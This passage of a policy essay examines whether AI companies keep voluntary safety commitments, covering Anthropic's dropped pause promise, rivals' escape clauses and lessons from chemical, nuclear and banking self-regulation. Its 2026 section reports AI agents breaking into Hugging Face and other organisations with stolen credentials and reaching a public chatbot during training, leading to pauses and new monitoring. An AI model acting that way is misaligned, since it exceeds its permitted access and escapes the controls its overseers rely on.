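The reviewers met many of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. They were well informed and asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusions. Anthropic improved the report after seeing their first draft, so METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. But the official review began after the release, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

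The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later model. He was alarmed that the company had gone ahead based on a staff survey, though he also thought every other company had a worse system.

In August 2025, OpenAI decided that GPT-5 did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches this threshold if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI relied mostly on automated tests, such as whether the model could reproduce published research and code changes made by the company's engineers. METR ran its own tests and estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. It agreed that the model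 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. However, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurances on some points and needed the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's decision looks less subjective, but it was easier, because GPT-5 still failed many of the tests. Anthropic had relied on comparable tests until its models began to pass them. A company can rely on test scores while they are low, but it has to use judgement when a model gets close to the threshold, which is also when a judgement that suits the company could do the most harm.

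### Would rules remove the bias?

If a company chooses its own fixed number, the bias that affects its judgement can also affect that choice, as the invented example of a company writing its own lax rule showed. Even with a fixed number, staff have to decide how hard to push the model during testing, which runs to count and whether a strange result is a mistake. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore doubted in 2002 that stricter accounting standards would fix auditing, because even a little ambiguity is enough to bias judgement, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web.

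A rule does have an advantage if the company writes it before seeing the results. The students who read the testimony before learning which side they were on disagreed much less. A company always knows it wants to release its models, so it can't be as impartial as they were, but it may not yet know which threshold would be convenient. The rule loses this advantage if the company can revise the threshold after seeing the scores. Anthropic's change to the biology trial would have been easier to trust if an outside body had approved it, or if the company had also reported results against the old figure for the next few models.

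Companies do sometimes reach conclusions that don't suit them. OpenAI found that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. This is what the experiments would predict, since auditors rejected most of the accounts they saw even when they were working for the company, and bias affected the borderline cases. In many businesses, the effects of such a small bias would average out to a tolerable level, but a frontier company makes too few release decisions for that, and one mistake could be irreversible.

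The size of the bias in a real company is also hard to estimate. AI companies have specialists, internal critics and a public that reads their reports, all of which might reduce it. But the people making the judgement also have colleagues who share their hopes, and far more money at stake than a $3 bonus, which might increase it. The research on lawsuits supports at least one easy precaution. Before the leaders see a recommendation, someone should write down the strongest case that the model has crossed the threshold, and the company should question the people who answered "no" as closely as those who answered "yes".

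## Can a company bind itself to stop?

A company that expects to be tempted or pressed into choosing badly can try to decide in advance and make the decision hard to reverse. This is called self-binding. Ulysses does it in the *Odyssey* when he wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release.

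Both sides of the dispute over Anthropic's policy use this image. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky complains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people read the policy that way, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression.

### Who holds the rope

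In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguished binding oneself from merely deciding. A person who binds herself acts now to make a certain later choice more likely, by changing something in the outside world. The act also has to be easier than the later choice would be without it. Giving one's car keys to a friend before a party meets these conditions, but resolving to take a taxi home doesn't, because it changes nothing outside one's own head.

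Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, described a harsher method that a clinic in Denver used with people addicted to cocaine. A patient wrote a letter confessing to the drug use and addressed it to someone who could ruin him, as a doctor might to the board that licensed him. The clinic kept the letter and would mail it if he failed a random drug test. The method depends on someone other than the patient running the test and holding the letter.

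In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that companies can make believable promises partly because other people can sue them. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, since lenders couldn't rely on its promise to repay. The policy Anthropic published in 2023 gave outsiders no comparable right, and the company's own board could change the text, so the company could release itself from its commitments.

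Such a promise can still bind the company a little, through its reputation and its staff. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. A company that drops such a practice might lose some of the people who joined because of it. But staff who helped to write a promise may agree that it has to be dropped, and many of them own shares.

Reputation also restrains a company only if somebody notices the change. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, it had not fully kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 first. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company's main list of changes did not mention that it had dropped this promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed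 it. Few people read marked-up copies, so the change did Anthropic very little harm until a journalist found it.

Elster later had doubts about applying self-binding to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or successors. Companies have the same difficulty. Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when the company promised to pause, and two and a half years later he led the effort to remove that promise.

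### Stopping alone and stopping together

Even a company that wants to stop may not want to stop alone. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 equally, and each must decide whether to halt work on a dangerous kind of model. A company that halts alone loses 20 of its 50 to its rival. Each company that continues also creates a risk that costs each of the two companies 10 on average. The figures are invented, and the first number in each cell is the company's own result.

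| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stops** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **Company continues** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

The company gets 10 more by continuing than by stopping, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both continue and get 30 each, even though they would each get 50 if both stopped.

Now suppose the company has publicly promised to stop, and breaking the promise would lower its payoff by 15 through lost trust. If the rival continues, the company gets 15 by breaking its promise and 20 by keeping it, so it stops. But it ends up worse off than if it had never promised, while its rival gets 60. A sensible company would therefore hesitate to make such a promise.

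An escape clause, which lets a company relax its commitments if a competitor hasn't adopted similar ones, removes this problem. The company then loses trust only if it continues after its rival has stopped. If both companies have made this conditional promise and one stops, the other gets 45 by continuing and 50 by stopping, so it stops too. If the rival has promised nothing, both continue as before.

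Karnofsky doubts that such a deal is available. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. In the example, a rival that put the risk at zero would expect 50 whether both stopped or neither did, so it would have no reason to agree. The table also leaves out people who own no part of either company. They bear most of the danger and might want one company to stop even if the other doesn't.

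### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The commitment included an exception from the start, which Anthropic later widened.

METR proposed a template for an exception when it introduced the idea of such policies. A developer could carry on if the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had tried every other way to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

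Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published with the AI policy research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's first exception was narrower. It applied in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent it.

The second version of the policy, from October 2024, covered much more ordinary circumstances. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add only a small risk. If it did lower them, it would admit how high the overall risk was and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. METR wanted a developer to exhaust its efforts at persuasion before using the exception, whereas Anthropic promised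 to make the effort if it used the exception.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise altogether. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals were lax, but now it starts with weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

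A company's starting level of precaution matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. A company that starts with strict precautions has to show that a rival is careless before it can relax them, while one that starts with weak precautions can wait for proof that its rivals are careful before it tightens them. Karnofsky acknowledges that it is very hard to find out how good a competitor's safeguards are or what its unreleased models can do, and he gives this as a reason against promising to pause whenever rivals' precautions are unproven. This difficulty is an equally good reason to distrust a company that uses its rivals' conduct to excuse its own.

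Anthropic did add a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective than its own, provided the cost is comparable.

Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause, which is weaker than its earlier promise to stop under specified conditions. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

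### What the other companies promised about their rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* normally requires the company to hold back a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but it allows an exception. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

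Google DeepMind's version is shorter and looser. In February 2025 it wrote that some precautions do society much less good if only one company takes them, and that its adoption of its own framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. It set no test for whether they have, and did not promise to announce any relaxation of its own precautions. It presented its stronger precautions as recommendations to the whole industry a year before Anthropic did, but this attracted far less attention, probably because Google had never given the impression that it would stop alone.

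OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the recent ones because it would force the company to act in public. But it shares a flaw with Anthropic's second version. Under both, a company measures the risk it adds against what its rivals have already done. If five companies in turn release similar models, each with slightly weaker safeguards than the last, the later ones can each argue that they made little difference, even though the public is much less safe. OpenAI's requirement to stay above the rival's level slows this decline but still lets a company lower its standards whenever the worst competitor does.

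### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics have a good case that it did. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and Habryka point to what Anthropic's staff used to say. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Habryka had many similar conversations. Employees told him the company aimed to protect its models from state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

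People relied on these assurances. According to thezvi, many who feared AI saw the policy as a compromise, in which Anthropic could go ahead for now because it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. Habryka adds that the assurances made working at Anthropic more socially acceptable and eased critics' pressure on its employees. Some people had already made major life decisions based on an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that understanding also lapsed. thezvi thinks the second disappointment will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's promises.

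Neither critic thinks Anthropic should have kept the promise just because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should face consequences for making a promise it couldn't keep. Hubinger has since defended his comments, saying he meant only that the policy stated clearly where its lines were, and did not promise that they would never move.

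Karnofsky replies that a unilateral pause was never a core aim. He and METR wanted to give companies urgent safety targets, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. None of this requires an unbreakable promise, since people work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public target. The text also always allowed for revision.

He also thinks a company could do harm by pausing alone. As long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous, most people would see the company as alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. A company that is winning can more credibly propose that everyone slow down. He can imagine situations where Anthropic ought to pause alone, and has written some of them down privately, but he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a rule that would still look right later.

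Several readers asked why Anthropic didn't keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky considers that option defensible but leans against it, because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for meeting the old standards and one for doing what was achievable. He also expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

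Karnofsky's account of what he wanted is credible, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic promised. Anthropic's policy used the word "commit", and its employees corrected people who doubted that the company meant it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A critic of Anthropic would struggle to win such a case, because the policy openly allowed the company to amend it. But the policy's escape clause is a poor defence of what happened in February, because it covered the case where a rival reached a dangerous threshold first, and Anthropic is now willing to get there first itself.

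Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer it. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, but it believed it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would encourage it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They choose the last because they think candour is better than a commitment the company won't keep, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

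This argument is persuasive for an open-ended pause that might last for years. But Anthropic could have promised a shorter one, such as a fixed two-month delay with a public explanation whenever a model crossed a threshold without the recommended safeguards. That would have set Anthropic back much less, and outsiders could have checked the dates to see whether it kept the promise. Williams and Freund themselves suggest other commitments that Anthropic could realistically have kept, such as having a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or getting the board's approval before releasing a sufficiently capable model.

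### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, which provided a broader test of unenforced promises. Sixteen companies had signed by the summer of 2024. They agreed, among other things, to have experts attack their models before release, protect unreleased model weights, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models could do.

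In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to grade sixteen companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

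A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The averages probably understate what companies did, but they fairly measure what an outsider could confirm, which for most companies was not much. The commitments were also fairly easy to keep, since none of them required a company to stop building or selling a model. If companies leave this much doubt about whether they kept these commitments, outsiders have little reason to count on a harder one.

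### What made companies stop in 2026

As far as outsiders know, Anthropic's promise to pause never made it pause. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to stop at some point. A prediction market that Habryka set up on the question had fallen to about 0 per cent by April 2026. Yet within months of dropping the promise, Anthropic had paused part of its training, and OpenAI had stopped work more than once.

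The break-in at Hugging Face triggered most of this. In July, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data processing systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations.

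OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running any task in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, and restarted such tasks one by one. On 7 August it also paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity abilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

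On 18 August OpenAI attributed a wider slowdown to the break-in and the evidence about Astra. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff tested their safeguards on smaller runs. The large run resumed on 28 August.

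OpenAI's framework has a rule about halting development, but the rule applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached that threshold until 1 September, after it had restarted the largest run. The company therefore paused before its rule strictly required it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, justified the pause by citing a much more general commitment to step in when a model's capabilities outpace the company's ability to make it safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

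Anthropic's pause became public at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks so that it could add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which models train. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set each reassigned team security criteria to meet. None of these measures came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which by then no longer specified when the company should pause.

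OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and testing of its most capable models, after another of its agents got into a public chatbot service during a training task. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of having to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing when it argued for common rules.

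On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In November OpenAI was still citing Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is different because, by the company's account, no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the chief executive's statement, which says the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few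 months apart. Mathur adds that the company was moving more than 100 further employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

| What stopped, and when | Trigger | Written rule or ad hoc decision | Length | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some work on Astra, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber abilities | Ad hoc, with a framework threshold in view | Until each task met the new security standards | None announced |
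| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra | Ad hoc, under a general commitment | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | None announced |
| Anthropic: some training environments, disclosed at the end of August | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Ad hoc | Several weeks | None announced |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models, September | An agent reached a public chatbot | Ad hoc | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | None announced |
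| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour and researchers' concerns | Company safety standards, applied to the case | Still held back on 18 November | None announced |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November to January | No incident; a higher standard | Ad hoc | At least six weeks | None of the dates; the delay appears in a stock market filing |

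Companies can evidently stop without an if-then rule that forces them to, which is a point in favour of judgement. Critics who expected commercial pressure to prevent any pause were too pessimistic. Each company also stopped without a guarantee that its rivals would do the same.

But an incident changes a company's incentives. Suppose that after a break-in, continuing would reduce the payoff of the company in the invented example by a further 15, through lawsuits, lost customers and angry politicians. If its rival continues, the company now gets 15 by continuing and 20 by stopping, so it stops out of self-interest. Most of the stops in the table followed something like this. They show that companies respond to embarrassing and expensive accidents, but they are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if its tests revealed a grave danger that nobody else had noticed.

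The new rules OpenAI wrote after the break-in include a proper stopping rule. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A company can accept such a rule more easily for a single training task than for its whole research programme, because pausing one task costs little and may last only a few hours.

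### The decisions to carry on

Anthropic's delay would be better evidence of self-restraint if outsiders could check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause because it would be so outrageous.

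In the October filing for its stock market flotation, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to its business. This provides some reassurance that the delay was real, because lying in such a document can bring legal penalties. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which is scornful about the announcement, believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. But the law is there to protect investors and benefits everyone else only incidentally. It doesn't oblige the company to finish the security work before it starts training again.

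It is also hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Tech Trenches notes that the company had released new models three weeks earlier. It also cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. That would be a far larger sacrifice than a six-week delay. In April thezvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. The four months might qualify, but Anthropic could continue development while it held back the release.

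Amodei has also made a new promise, in a parenthesis. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei would recognise such a situation or why he would then act on it. The 2023 promise named conditions that critics could hold the company to, whereas this one depends entirely on what its leaders believe. The research on conflicts of interest suggests that they would be slow to change their minds.

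Outsiders can count the times a company stopped, but they rarely learn how often its leaders considered stopping and went ahead. Six stops in five months could come from a company that halts work at every serious warning or from one that ignores nine warnings in ten. If OpenAI published how many safety reviews it held on whether to move a model to a new stage, and how many ended in a refusal or a delay, outsiders could start to tell which kind of company it is.

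## What happened in industries that wrote and policed their own codes?

Six pauses in five months is a short record. Other industries have run voluntary codes for decades. Some of them had to report their pollution, accidents or profits regardless of the codes, so researchers could check whether the codes changed anything. The chemical industry's code is probably the best studied.

### How Responsible Care worked

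In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already declining. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

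The industry's main trade association therefore launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. These were fairly detailed about which programmes companies should run and which specialists they should employ, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less office paper.

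Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so at the time King and Lenox were writing. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for the weak enforcement, since it often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking an agreement.

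### Did the members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals, giving more weight to those for which a smaller spill legally counts as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

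The companies that joined were mostly large and well known, with a lot to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than other companies in the same line of business. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

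The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members sped up their cuts. Members were cutting emissions no faster than they had before 1990. A trade association could easily have presented the industry-wide fall as a success for its code.

The study covers only emissions, while the codes also dealt with matters such as emergency planning and transport. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. The statistical models explained only a small part of why some companies improved more than others.

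The biggest problem in measuring the programme's effect is that companies chose whether to join. A company that was going to clean up anyway might join and make the programme look good, while one that was struggling might join to get help and make it look bad. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for factors that made a plant's owner more likely to join but had no direct effect on that plant. One was the situation of the owner's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work, so its Louisiana plant may join the programme even though nothing has changed in Louisiana.

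A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that belonging to the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of progress.

The method assumes that a company like Dow doesn't apply in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. The estimate also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and mostly found no effect on pollution per employee, with increases of 7 to 9 per cent in some calculations. So the evidence that members failed to improve is much firmer than the evidence on how much worse they got.

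King and Lenox suggest that a pollution code could increase pollution by acting as a smoke screen. Outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when they have all signed the same code, and a company that has an accident can point out that it followed accepted practice. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its programme. The programme therefore gave members' reputations some protection whether or not they polluted less. An agreement like the one at Seoul could help a careless AI company in the same way if the public took a signature as proof of good practice.

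### Why accidents were different

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more favourable result on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and concluded that Responsible Care had made them less common. The estimated reduction depends heavily on the method. It is about three accidents a year per 100 plants in one calculation and less than one in another.

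Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010. They think the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up by then.

If the early benefit was real, it was probably because a company suffers much of the damage when its own plant explodes. It loses equipment and production, its staff get hurt, and everyone knows whose plant it was. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people, who may never learn the source. A code without sanctions can help a company do what is already in its interest, by spreading good methods and reminding managers to use them, but it has little effect on harm to others.

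Most of the AI companies' pauses in 2026 fit this pattern, but the pattern is less encouraging about harm that would be hard to trace to a particular model.

### What happened when outsiders began to check

The association's members were supposed to be open about their safety and environmental policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested this by ringing 192 plants and asking nine questions. According to figures from Li and colleagues, only about one plant in ten answered them all. In 1996 the association tried to improve its checks by introducing reviews by other companies in the industry, but the reviewers did not audit anyone or look for breaches of the law. When the campaign group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

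In 2002 the association approved compulsory third-party certification, to start in 2005. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an association official who responded to King and Lenox's findings by citing the new management system and outside security checks. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research had directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

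Later studies did not find that third-party certification reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions, though an early draft had suggested a reduction. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification may still have effects too small to detect in these samples.

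One explanation is that the certifiers checked management systems. They could confirm that a company set targets, monitored its progress and corrected its mistakes, but the company chose the targets. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures has a similar limit.

### Nuclear power and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The usual example of self-regulation that works is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The political scientist Joseph Rees described it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a title that refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

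The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets standards for how companies run, maintain and staff their nuclear plants, and these are meant to be higher than the legal minimum. About every two years it sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies, who can recognise a badly run control room from experience and can take good ideas home with them. The team watches people work and reads the paperwork. INPO then rates the plant from one to five and discusses the rating with the company's chief executive.

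Once a year the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gathers the chief executives in private and shows them how their plants compare. The head of the worst plant has to sit among people who know that his next mistake could put them out of business. The companies also jointly own an insurer that requires its customers to belong to INPO and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.

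The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO's oversight. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, industry peer pressure failed on its own but was very effective once the regulator had acted. INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to make lasting improvements. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's chairman and president both left early in 1988.

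Safety did improve. American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two a decade later. Rees gives INPO a good deal of the credit, but it is hard to say how much it deserves, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, since every company with a nuclear plant joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same problem with self-regulation in concentrated industries generally.

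INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the commission had been inspecting the plant during the years the hole grew.

Fear of a meltdown does not by itself make an industry careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

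The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports and ratings confidential. This helps plant staff to be frank with inspectors, but it also means the public cannot check the results. A similar body for AI might make the companies safer while disclosing less to the public than Anthropic's Risk Reports do.

### Northern Rock and the principles that nobody applied

In British banking, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set eleven principles and let firms decide how to meet them. One required a firm to maintain "adequate financial resources". Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, raised roughly three-quarters of its money from financial markets rather than savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the loans it relied on. The next month, savers queued outside its branches in the first run on a British bank since 1866.

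Northern Rock had to follow detailed rules on capital as well as the principles that critics blamed, and it satisfied those rules. In June 2007 the FSA let it start using its own models to calculate how much capital it needed under new international rules. The required amount fell, so the bank announced a 30 per cent increase in its dividend. The capital rules were about losses on loans, but the danger came from the bank's funding.

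*The supervision of Northern Rock: a lessons learned review* (2008), by the FSA's internal auditors, mostly found fault with the FSA's supervision of the bank. In 2006 the supervisors gave the bank three years until its next full assessment, the longest period available, and did not require it to follow a programme for reducing its risks. Responsibility for supervising it passed between three heads of department in under three years. The auditors could not confirm that the supervisors had properly applied the FSA's method for assessing risk.

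A comparison with the FSA's supervision of other large firms showed that Northern Rock was an extreme case. Because the same principles applied to all of these firms, the principles can't explain why the FSA supervised Northern Rock so badly.

The FSA could enforce a broad principle when it was watching closely. In 2004 traders at Citigroup sold more than €11 billion of European government bonds within seconds and then bought some of them back at lower prices. The following year the FSA made the bank pay about £14 million for breaching principles that required it to take due care and control its business.

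In 2009 Hector Sants, chief executive of the Financial Services Authority, conceded that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles" and promised much more intrusive supervision. But detailed rules need supervisors too, and in this case the supervisors had not examined closely enough how the bank would survive if its lenders stopped funding it.

### Accountants and the edge of a rule

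Chemicals, nuclear power and banking differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of precision. Accounting researchers have come closer, because they can give people the same transaction and change only the wording of the standard.

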